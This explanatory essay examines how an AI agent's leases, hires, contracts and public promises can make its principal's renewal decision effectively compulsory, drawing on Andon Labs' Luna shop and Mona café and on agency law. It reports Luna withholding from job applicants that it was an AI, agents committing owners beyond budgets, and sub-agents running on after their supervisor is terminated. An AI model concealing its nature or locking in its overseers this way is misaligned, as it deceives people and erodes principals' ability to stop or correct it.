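# How commitments made by a long-running AI agent can make renewing its mandate effectively compulsory

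## What a renewal decides and what it costs to say no

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. It sends messages, spends money, runs programs and sometimes hires people. Its principal is the person or organization that it acts for and that can end its authority. Its mandate is that authority, with its goal, scope, budget and end date. The renewal is the principal's decision whether to continue the mandate, made when the end date arrives or when an event the principal named beforehand occurs.

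An agent with a long task may work for months between renewals, and in that time it may sign contracts, hire staff and make promises in the principal's name. The principal can still refuse to renew its mandate, but these commitments may make refusal so damaging that almost no report on the agent's work, however bad, would justify it.

### A shop with an agent in charge

A shop in San Francisco has most of the elements of this problem on a small scale. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the instruction to run a store. Luna picked the stock and hired two people. Andon Labs is the principal, and the instruction, budget and card make up the mandate.

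One of Andon Labs' founders told Business Insider that people at the company had helped Luna sign the lease, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna hired the store's two workers, but they are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in its voice, Luna takes responsibility for any failure of the store. Andon Labs would still have to pay the rent, which comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the budget Luna received.

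The etailment article *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model behind Luna had cost about the same amount. Andon Labs does not leave Luna alone for months at a time. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a system that constantly compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts the staff when it breaks a rule. But a less attentive owner might come back after five months, see these figures and have to decide whether to renew Luna's mandate.

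### Mandates that run out

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to build an end date into an agent's authority. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) have the owner sign a "standing delegation" that names the agent, the widest scope it may have, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. The agent cannot act on this document directly. At the start of each working cycle, the system uses it to issue a short-lived permit for that cycle's task and attaches the owner's current rules, so rule changes take effect in the next cycle. After the expiry date, the system can no longer issue permits, and the agent stops unless the owner signs again. Kaul and colleagues present this as a design and had no test results to report yet. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also includes duration in the mandate, along with goals, scope, risk tolerance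 and constraints, and requires that the principal be able to revoke the whole mandate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sorts delegations into types that access-control software can check, and one of these types is authority with an expiry time.

An expiry date is a crude trigger for a renewal decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a credential can remain valid after its task ends or expire partway through. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, tie the decision to events instead. In their scheme, the user decides in advance which changes to the agent or its task leave a grant of authority in force. Any other change, perhaps a new underlying model or a move from drafting messages to sending them, suspends the grant, and only a new grant from the user can raise the outer limit on what the agent may do.

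All of these mechanisms control what the agent does next. An expired permit keeps the agent from signing another lease but does not end the lease it has already signed. Something similar can happen in software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running, unseen and ungoverned. That problem has a technical remedy, because the stop signal can be passed down to the sub-agents. But a landlord has no duty to obey a stop signal. If the shop's owner does nothing on the expiry date, the agent's authority lapses, but the rent is still due on the first of the month.

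### Replace the agent, change its task or close the venture

A principal that dislikes what it finds at a renewal can replace the agent and keep the venture. It can also keep the agent and change its task, for instance from opening new shops to running the existing one. Or it can close the venture.

Writers on agent software already separate some of these choices. Ferreira distinguishes between ending an agent's authority to act for someone and switching the agent off, and notes that different parties may hold these powers, as when a vendor operates an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to dismiss software that acts inside their online accounts without losing the accounts. Dismissing an agent while keeping the shop applies the same idea to a case where more is at stake.

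A principal who declines to renew an agent's mandate can close the venture or replace the agent, and different commitments obstruct each choice. A lease makes closing expensive but does not protect the agent's position, because a new agent can pay the rent just as well. Replacing the agent becomes expensive when only the agent holds certain knowledge, such as which supplier agreed to take back unsold stock or how the ordering software fits together. A principal that is closing the shop needs only enough of that knowledge to settle the accounts.

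Luna has already been through something close to a replacement. The shop opened with an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist, and by July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway. The shop and its lease continued. Whether this made Luna a new agent depends partly on the definition. Zhang and Zhang define the agent as the model together with its memory, tools and instructions, so on their account a new model with the old memory is a changed agent whose permissions need to be reviewed again.

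A principal that overlooks the option of replacing the agent will also misjudge whether to close the shop. If a better agent could turn the shop round, the value of keeping it open is its value under that agent, minus the cost of the changeover. The discussion below is about closing, and uses "continuing" to mean the best available way of keeping the shop open.

### The stopping rule

At a renewal, sunk cost is easily confused with the cost of saying no. Sunk cost is money the principal has spent and cannot recover, whatever it decides now. Most of the roughly $40,000 spent from Luna's budget is probably sunk, apart from stock the owner could still sell. Sunk cost should not affect the decision, although the record of what the money bought is useful evidence about the months to come. People let it affect their decisions anyway, a habit that organizational researchers call escalation of commitment.

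Exit cost is what the principal must pay or lose if it ends the mandate now because of commitments already made, such as rent to the end of a lease, severance pay, and penalties for cancelled orders. Whether the principal bears this cost depends on the renewal decision, so the principal has to count it when deciding.

Write G for the expected value of continuing, with everything the principal will gain and pay from today onward, and X for the exit cost. Continuing is worth G and stopping is worth −X. The principal should therefore stop only if

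G < −X.

If the agent has made no commitments, the exit cost X is zero, and the principal stops any venture that it expects to make a loss. If X is $300,000, the principal does better to continue even a venture that it expects to lose $299,000. G covers whatever the principal values, which need not be profit. The founders of Andon Labs told Observer that they run the shop to find out what such agents can and cannot handle, so for them a shop that loses money may still have a positive G.

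Rent still owed under a lease lowers G and is also part of X. If Luna's lease had begun when the shop opened, 31 months of rent, or $232,500, would remain at the five-month mark. If the shop will earn $100,000 before rent over those months, G is −$132,500. On a monthly tenancy at the same rent, the owner would close. With the lease, and assuming that the owner can neither sublet nor settle with the landlord, closing loses $232,500 and staying loses $132,500, so the owner stays. An owner who counts the rent only in X will compare a gain of $100,000 with a loss of $232,500 and wrongly conclude that the shop is thriving. One who counts it only in G will close the shop and still owe the rent. When the rent is counted in both, it cancels out, and the decision depends only on whether the shop will earn anything before rent. On a monthly tenancy, the shop would have to earn $232,500 before rent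 over the same months to justify staying open.

(A half-finished project can produce the same stubborn result through G alone, because only the money still to be spent counts against the finished value; economists who study why funders cannot refuse more money to bad projects call this the soft budget constraint.)

The cost of ending a delegation is easy to leave out. *Delegation Accounting*, an undated guide to pricing delegated work from Delegation Risk Framework, describes a courier delivering a gem for which a buyer will pay $1,000. It subtracts the courier's $50 fee and $30 for the chance of loss or theft, leaving a net value of $920. The calculation has no entry for calling the courier back. That hardly matters for a single delivery, but if an agent has spent six months signing contracts, the missing entry could be the largest.

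### What a review is worth

In this example, an agent has run a larger venture of the same sort for six months with nobody checking on it. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Before the review, the principal knows only that G is equally likely to be anywhere from −$400,000 to +$600,000. The average is $100,000, so without a review the principal would continue. The review then reveals G.

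If X is zero, the principal stops whenever G is negative, which happens 40% of the time. Stopping then avoids an average loss of $200,000, so the review is worth 40% of that, or $80,000. If X is $300,000, the principal stops only when G is below −$300,000, which happens 10% of the time. Stopping then saves the loss minus the exit cost, an average of $50,000, so the review is worth $5,000. If X is $400,000, stopping is no better than continuing even in the worst case, so the review is worth nothing.

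For any exit cost X up to $400,000, the chance of a stop is (400,000 − X) / 1,000,000, and the average value of the review in dollars is (400,000 − X)² / 2,000,000.

| Exit cost X | Reviews that end in a stop | Average value of the review |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $80,000 |
| $100,000 | 30% | $45,000 |
| $200,000 | 20% | $20,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| $400,000 | 0% | $0 |

The right-hand column shows the option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Because of the square, it falls faster than the chance of stopping. The first $100,000 of exit cost cuts the chance of stopping by a quarter and the option value by 44%. The values in the column are upper limits, because an imprecise estimate of G is worth less than an exact one, and a real review gives only an imprecise estimate, quite possibly from records that the agent itself kept.

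Most of the principal's loss is not an exit payment. Raising the exit cost X from zero to $300,000 lowers the principal's average result from $180,000 to $105,000. Of that $75,000 difference, $30,000 comes from the exit cost itself, which the principal pays in one case out of ten. The other $45,000 comes from ventures that lose up to $300,000, which the principal would have closed but now keeps open. These look like ordinary trading losses in the books, so readers would not connect them to the lease.

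The commitments could still be worthwhile, since a long lease may come at a lower rent and staff may work better with secure contracts. But in this example the better terms would have to raise G by about $80,000 to make up for the lost freedom, and an agent that compares only the two rents will not account for that loss.

A low option value also gives the principal less reason to audit the agent's work. If an audit costs $10,000, then at an exit cost of $300,000 it is no longer worth buying just to decide whether to close, and a principal with no other use for it could reasonably approve the renewal without review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many requests for reauthorization cause fatigue and blanket approvals. High exit costs could lead to blanket approvals even with only two requests a year.

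### When a renewal is effectively compulsory

A renewal is effectively compulsory when hardly anything the principal could learn would make stopping the better choice, even if no law or contract forbids refusal. In the example, this description fits completely at an exit cost of $400,000 and fairly well at $300,000. Any line between "free" and "compulsory" would be arbitrary because the difference is one of degree, and the chance that the principal will stop is a reasonable measure of it.

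The chance that a review ends in a stop depends on how X compares with the worst news the principal could plausibly get, so the size of X is not very informative by itself. If G could lie anywhere from −$1,000,000 to +$1,200,000, its average would still be $100,000, but 32% of reviews would end in a stop even with an exit cost of $300,000. A low chance of stopping doesn't by itself show that the owner is trapped, because a venture that can hardly fail passes every review without any commitments. The better measure is how much the commitments lower the chance of stopping, which in the example is from 40% to 10%.

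How hard it is to refuse can also depend on what the owner is refusing. An owner who cannot afford to close a shop may still be able to replace its agent in an afternoon. The difficulty also changes with time. The rent owed under a lease shrinks every month, so an owner who is stuck at this renewal may be free at the next one. Part of the value of continuing today is that stopping may be cheaper later, provided the agent signs nothing new in the meantime.

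## Contracts and hires that outlast the mandate

Contracts are the most obvious source of exit costs, and they outlast the mandate of the agent that signed them. The reasons are easiest to see with human agents, because courts worked out the rules for them long before AI agents existed.

### How an agent's signature binds its principal

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is the usual statement of the American rules. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, published it in 2006, and courts rely on it heavily although it is not a statute. Under the Restatement, an agent can bind a principal through actual or apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that it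 may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

Suppose a shop owner hires a human manager and privately forbids any order above $1,000. The manager orders $4,000 worth of candles. The manager had no actual authority, but the owner had put the manager in charge of the shop, shop managers routinely place such orders, and the candle supplier didn't know about the limit. The manager therefore had apparent authority, and the owner owes the supplier $4,000.

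When an agent signs a contract for a named owner, the contract is between the owner and the supplier. The agent does not normally become a party, and dismissing the agent does not by itself end the contract. The contract ends when its own terms provide for that, when both parties agree to end it, or when a rule of law releases them.

If the manager had neither kind of authority, the owner can refuse the candles. The owner can also accept the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Conduct may be enough, so an owner who learns of the order and goes on selling the candles has probably ratified it. Ratification requires knowledge of the important facts, and it covers the whole deal, so the owner cannot keep the candles and reject the price. An owner who reviews six months of unsupervised work will read about some deals for the first time, and by then carrying on as before may become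 bound, without intending it, by deals the owner could have refused.

### Outsiders who have not heard

If a mandate has an expiry date, the agent's actual authority ends on that date. If the principal revokes the mandate early, actual authority ends once the agent has notice. Apparent authority can last longer, because under the *Restatement* it ends only when an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal.

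Suppose a supplier has filled an order from the same shop address every two weeks for five months. The agent's mandate lapses on the 31st, nobody tells the supplier, and another order arrives on the 2nd. The supplier has good reason to ship it, and the owner will probably have to pay. The owner could have prevented this by emailing the supplier, but after months of delegation the agent may have the only complete list of whom to notify.

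The danger is smaller with software in one respect. A dismissed manager can still phone in an order, but under the scheme of Kaul and colleagues, in which the system stops issuing work permits at the expiry date, the agent could not send one after that date. Standing orders, scheduled messages and card numbers stored with vendors would still keep working without the agent. A human who signs without authority usually has to compensate the outsider, but a program has no money of its own, so a disappointed supplier will seek compensation from the owner.

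Formal requirements protect owners from some of the largest commitments. California requires a lease of more than a year to be in writing, and an agent that signs one needs its owner's written authority. Without that authority, an agent that appears to be in charge generally could not commit its owner to a three-year lease, although courts make exceptions when the other side has relied on the deal. Routine inventory orders have no comparable safeguard.

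### Whether software can be an agent in law

These rules were made for people, and how far they apply to software is unsettled. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between persons. Under its commentary, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. On this view, Luna is not Andon Labs' legal agent.

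Contracts made by an AI agent can bind its owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of the terms, and a program can form one with a human. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

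Most of the uncertainty is in that last condition. Neither statute specifies when the act of a program that chooses its own steps counts as its owner's act. The 1999 statute's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw in their comments that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

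For an ordinary stock order, it hardly matters whether a court calls the software an agent or a tool, because the owner pays either way. The difference could matter when the software does something bizarre. Under agency law, the owner would argue that the outsider had reason to doubt the agent's authority. If the software is a tool, the owner has to rely on the law of mistake, which often protects the owner less. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed them, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held, with one judge dissenting, that it had no right to do so. The majority found that the programmer of the winning side's software had not known of any mistake. That software followed fixed rules, but when a language model drafts its own terms, there may be no programmer whose knowledge of the deal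 a court could usefully examine.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law published a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that deals with this more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. The model law has force only in countries that enact it. There, it would give an owner a defense against the strangest contracts, but not against an unwise lease at a normal rent.

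Scholars disagree about what legal standing AI agents should have. *Responsible AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) argues that AI agents should not have legal personhood and that humans are responsible for what the agents do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to identify problems with delegating to software, such as unequal information and wide discretion. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make fast, opaque decisions. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes that some AI systems should be able to hold property and make contracts in their own right.

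The last proposal could, in theory, reduce a principal's exit cost. If Luna were the tenant, the landlord could claim only against Luna's assets, and Andon Labs could leave without owing the rent. But a sensible landlord would ask Andon Labs to guarantee the rent, which would restore most of the exit cost. Under current law, an owner should assume that any contract the agent signs will bind the owner.

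### Terms that make stopping expensive

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly all of the United States, either side can usually end an open-ended supply agreement by giving reasonable notice. A fixed term removes that option, so a shop that signs for three years of deliveries and closes after one has broken the contract for the other two.

Breaking a contract seldom costs the full remaining price, because the other side can often limit its loss. The earlier calculation for Luna's shop, with 31 months of rent ($232,500) outstanding, assumed that the owner could neither sublet nor settle. But in California, when a tenant breaks a lease and leaves, the landlord can generally claim only the remaining rent minus whatever loss the tenant proves the landlord could reasonably have avoided. If a new tenant would take the space at the same rent after six months,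 the exit cost falls to $45,000 plus the landlord's costs in finding that tenant. Staying open lost $132,500 in the earlier example, so the owner would now close.

A lease can remove much of this relief. California lets a landlord keep the lease in force and collect rent from a tenant who has left, if the lease reserves this right and allows the tenant to sublet on reasonable terms. The tenant then has to find a replacement. Two leases with the same rent and length can therefore have very different exit costs.

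A minimum-purchase term obliges the buyer to take a certain quantity or pay for the shortfall. It costs a failing business the most, because a shop with few customers has to pay for goods it cannot sell. A busy shop would have bought the stock anyway, so the minimum adds nothing to its costs. If the buyer refuses the goods, the seller can usually resell them and claim only the difference in price. But goods printed with the shop's name have no other buyer, so the seller can often claim the full price.

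Automatic renewal can commit a principal who does nothing. Suppose an agent's mandate comes up for renewal on December 31. A yearly software contract ends the same day but renews for another year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice, which means by October 2. By the time the principal reviews the agent's work, the next year's fees are already part of the exit cost. New York law protects businesses in certain service contracts by making a renewal clause unenforceable unless the provider sends a written reminder 15 to 30 days before the notice deadline. But if the agent handles the mail, the reminder may never reach the person who would want to cancel.

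An early-termination fee raises the exit cost if the customer could otherwise leave for nothing, but can lower it if the alternative is a fixed term with no way out. A right to leave a $7,500-a-month lease by paying six months' rent would limit the exit cost to $45,000, however many years remain. A termination-for-convenience clause, which lets a party leave without giving a reason, can reduce the cost further.

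If a company has $50,000 left and owes $232,500 in rent, it can become insolvent, and its shareholders will normally lose no more than they put in. Landlords therefore often ask the owners of a young company to guarantee the rent personally. An owner who has done so and then closes the business may lose savings that were never invested in it. California requires the guarantor's written promise, so an agent's authority to act for the company does not by itself let it commit the founder's personal assets. This rule gives little protection to a founder who signs whatever the agent presents.

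Loans work in a similar way. Business loans often have an acceleration clause that lets the lender demand the whole balance at once if the borrower stops trading. An owner who could comfortably have repaid over five years may then need the money in a month. This is a realistic possibility for AI agents, since Luna has already applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Bloomberg.

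The dates of contracts matter as much as their terms. Suppose an owner has two shops, each on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. If both leases start on the same day, the owner can close both shops after 36 months and owe no further rent. If the second lease starts 18 months after the first, and the agent renews each for three years as it expires, the owner can never close both without owing rent. Even at the best moment, when one lease has just expired, the other has 18 months left and the exit cost is $135,000. An agent can produce this pattern without planning to, by signing each contract as it is needed.

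### What an owner owes the people an agent hired

In most of the United States, a small workforce is cheap to dismiss because employment is normally "at will", meaning either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. California requires employers to pay all outstanding wages immediately on dismissal, but has no general rule requiring severance pay. An agent that promises staff a fixed term or a severance package creates an exit cost that the law does not require.

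A large workforce is harder to dismiss quickly. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before certain layoffs and closings, including closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. California's version covers sites with 75 or more workers. For 50 people who earn $5,000 a month, 60 days' pay is about $500,000. An owner who gives notice in time gets two months' work for that money, though a closing business may have little use for the work. An owner who waits until the renewal date to decide can no longer close on that date with proper notice.

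European rules start to apply at lower numbers. The European Union's directive on collective redundancies can apply when an employer with between 21 and 99 workers at a site dismisses as few as ten of them within 30 days. The employer must then consult the workers' representatives and notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally take effect no sooner than 30 days after that notice. Sweden also protects individual employees. An employer needs objective grounds to dismiss a permanent employee, which can include closing the business, and must give at least one month's notice, rising to six months after ten years' service. Employers can hire someone on probation for up to six months, with only two weeks' notice, but the job then becomes permanent if they do nothing. Ending the mandate can therefore become more expensive while an agent works unsupervised, even if the agent signs nothing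 new.

Courts may also consider what a new employee gave up to take the job. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist resigned from his job to accept an offer, and the new employer withdrew it before he started. The new job would have been at will, so the employer could have dismissed him on his first day. The Minnesota Supreme Court still allowed him to recover what he had lost by relying on the promise. Some courts in other states do not follow this decision, and it gives little help to someone who has already worked for several months.

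Employees' moral claim on the principal extends further than their legal one. Someone who left a secure job because the principal's agent described a growing business has lost income, and perhaps seniority. How the agent recruits can strengthen the claim. Observer reports that Luna did not always tell applicants in phone interviews that it was an AI, and that it told an Andon Labs employee that disclosure would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. Applicants who don't know that their manager is part of an experiment cannot judge how long the job is likely to last.

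Adults who accept at-will jobs arguably accept the risk of losing them, and a higher wage may already compensate them for it. They do not seem to be owed permanent work in a shop without customers, but they may still be owed fair warning, some pay while they look for other work, and an honest reference. A principal that accepts this claim should add the money to X, the exit cost in the stopping rule, even where no court would order the payment. This gives the claim a definite price, and does not justify keeping a failing venture open indefinitely for the sake of its staff.

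### Andon Market

Andon Labs is itself the tenant and the legal employer at its San Francisco shop, so the two largest commitments there, the lease and the hires, raise no question of agency law. The company signed the lease before it gave Luna the space to "do whatever it wanted with it", in the words of the launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*.

In *On Running a Real Business*, dated 13 days after the opening, Luna describes approving smaller contracts with no human approval beforehand, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and deals to sell local artists' work on consignment. Luna also found painters and other contractors through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. Andon Labs has told the public that Luna runs the shop, so a supplier or artist could reasonably believe that Luna had authority to make these deals, and a private limit on Luna's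 orders would be hard to enforce against them. Consignment deals are at least cheap to exit, because the shop usually pays the artist only after a sale and can return unsold work.

The shop had lost about $13,000 when Luna put its break-even point at about $500 in sales a day, bzh.life reports. Luna later estimated monthly costs at roughly $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, according to Observer. That is a loss of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. If the rent comes out of Luna's $100,000 budget, the money would last 12 to 16 months at that rate. etailment reported that the budget fell by a little under $40,000 in about five months, which fits the shorter end of that range. The lease runs for 36 months, so $150,000 to $180,000 of rent would remain unpaid when the money ran out.

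A spending cap limits the cash that leaves an agent's account but not the obligations the agent takes on, because signing a contract may require little cash. Suppose each lease required $15,000 on signing, covering one month's rent and an equal deposit. An agent with $100,000 and the authority to rent shops could sign six such leases and have $10,000 left. It would have stayed within its budget while committing its owner to $1.62 million in rent. Andon Labs avoided this danger by making the lease decision itself.

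As far as any report shows, the lease has not forced the founders to continue. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the shop would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, though they considered a later profit feasible as AI models improved. One of them, Axel Backlund, told Observer that he hoped to keep Luna running for the whole three years. The lease would become a burden only if the founders changed their minds about continuing.

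Publicity may be worth more to Andon Labs than the shop's sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as a marketing tool for the company. A reporter who visited in September found no customers, nothing useful and rapid losses, according to the summary in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), but the visit probably brought the experiment more attention. An ordinary shopkeeper with the same lease and sales would be in a much worse position.

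### The August dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss one of the shop's workers, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the staff handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. But Luna had forgotten the handbook and excused the lateness for weeks, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator*. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit.

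Luna first issued warnings and arranged extra training, without changing the employment contract. It then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Lukas Petersson, the other founder, said that a human manager would have acted much sooner. When Andon Labs replayed the situation with other AI models, the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more, The Star reports.

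The episode is some evidence that an agent can be quicker to take on a commitment than to end one. Luna hired people within weeks of receiving its instructions but needed prompting to let one go. This evidence is limited because it concerns a single worker and a lapse of memory explains much of the delay. The company's own replays suggest that newer models might not share this reluctance. The Star reports that Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, while Stan reports that it was using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

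Reports also differ on how much power Luna has over staff. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which cites *Time*, says the company's managers step in only when a decision is illegal or unethical. bzh.life says they decide personnel matters themselves and make sure that workers get paid when Luna cancels a shift. Legally, any dismissal is the company's act. The company's launch post promised that no one's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, but added "For now", as Fortune (2026) noted. That promise protects the workers from Luna's mistakes, but it also leaves Andon Labs with the cost of any hire that Luna would reverse.

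### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' second venture is a clearer example of an agent making a long contract itself. In spring 2026 the company opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent named Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini model. Andon Labs again signed the lease, according to lukaspetersson's *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. But Mona signed a three-year electricity contract, according to *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* on the coffee trade site Qahwa World.

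A three-year electricity contract is long for this café. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that a few weeks after opening, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left, and that it was unclear how long the experiment would last. Leaving the contract would cost little if it charges only for the power used, but a fixed-price contract might carry an exit fee. A human manager might well have signed the same contract, since a longer term often brings a steadier price. But with a budget that could run out within months, the right to cancel was probably worth more than a small saving on the bill.

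Mona also took payment for things the café had yet to deliver. A man who wanted to give away free coffee paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for one cup, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The two payments made up about a third of the café's roughly $4,000 in revenue over its first 14 days. They count as revenue when the money arrives, but if the café had closed the next week, it would have had to return much of the money or leave up to 300 code holders without their coffee. An owner who looked only at the sales figures would have thought the business healthier and missed the added cost of closing it.

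An agent can also make its own promises harder to keep. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report on a later visit, found the café still open and still unprofitable. A barista said that Mona had stopped ordering fresh pastries in the summer to avoid waste, and that customers were walking out. If the startup's three months had not yet run out, the café had stopped selling the kind of product the startup had paid to name. The report should be read with some caution because it says the café opened in June, while earlier coverage says April.

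If Andon Labs hired the baristas on probation in April, as Swedish law allows, their jobs would have become permanent in October without anyone deciding it. Kenh14 also reports that Andon Labs has moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI. That change does not affect the electricity contract, which will end in 2029 if it runs its full term.

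## Public statements and the people who rely on them

An agent can make a public statement in a minute, at no cost, and without the second party that a contract requires. Suppose an agent running a shop announces in November that a second shop will open on March 1, and invites local artists to prepare work for it. The owner will review the agent's mandate on January 15. No artist has signed anything or paid a deposit. If the owner decides in January to stop, the announcement may still add to X, the exit cost. A court may order compensation, the public may think less of the owner, and the artists may have spent money that the owner feels obliged to repay.

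### Liability without a contract

American courts sometimes make people pay for losses that others suffered by relying on their promises, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. An artist would have to show that the owner made a promise, that the owner should have expected the artist to act on it, that the artist did so, and that only enforcing the promise would avoid injustice. The court can limit the award to what the artist lost by relying on the promise, excluding expected profit. The pharmacist in *Grouse* won on this basis after resigning from one job for another that never began.

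In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a supermarket chain's representative assured a Wisconsin baker that $18,000 would be enough to get him a franchise store. The baker sold his bakery and put money down on a site, as the chain had urged. The chain then kept raising the sum until the deal collapsed. The two sides had no contract, because they had never settled the store's size, design or lease. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held the chain liable for losses the baker had suffered by relying on its assurances.

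Many such claims fail because the words were vague or only described a plan. "We hope to open in March" is a forecast, while "we will open on March 1, so start work now" is much closer to a promise. In England and Canada, courts generally accept promissory estoppel only as a defense, so an artist there could not sue on it.

False statements about existing facts come under a different rule, negligent misrepresentation. If the agent falsely tells the artists that the owner has already leased the second shop, an artist who loses money by believing it may have a claim, even where a broken promise would not give them one.

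### Chatbots that misinformed customers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a statement by an AI system, is of this second type. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, heard the case of a traveler who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

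To win, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal member saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

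Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price of the flights and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees. Air Canada therefore in effect had to honor the discount its chatbot had described. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

A German court went further in May 2026, in a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. A cosmetic-treatment company's chatbot had falsely told a questioner that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training material contained no such claim. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still treated the answers as the company's own conduct, because the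 company had chosen to use the chatbot, could set limits on it, and had fixed it easily after the complaint. The court banned the claims, but the case did not involve any customer's losses. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

A Chinese court reached the opposite result. After a user caught an AI app inventing a university campus, the app promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He did, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration, and Sixth Tone reports a second reason, that the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf. A shop owner would find it hard to use that second reason, because owners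 put an agent in charge precisely so that it can deal with suppliers and customers. The app, by contrast, was a general question-answering service, and its promise had nothing to do with its developer's plans.

No US court appeared to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

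These decisions all concern chatbots that answered questions. An agent that runs a business for months makes many more statements, and more of them are about the future. The owner in the example should expect to answer for the agent's words as if an employee had written them. The artists' chances of recovering anything would then depend mostly on what the agent wrote and whether it was reasonable for them to act on it.

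### Reputation and audience costs

Political scientists have studied how backing down harms a reputation more closely than most business researchers have, because it may help to explain how wars start. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an "audience cost", a penalty from the people watching that grows as the public confrontation goes on.

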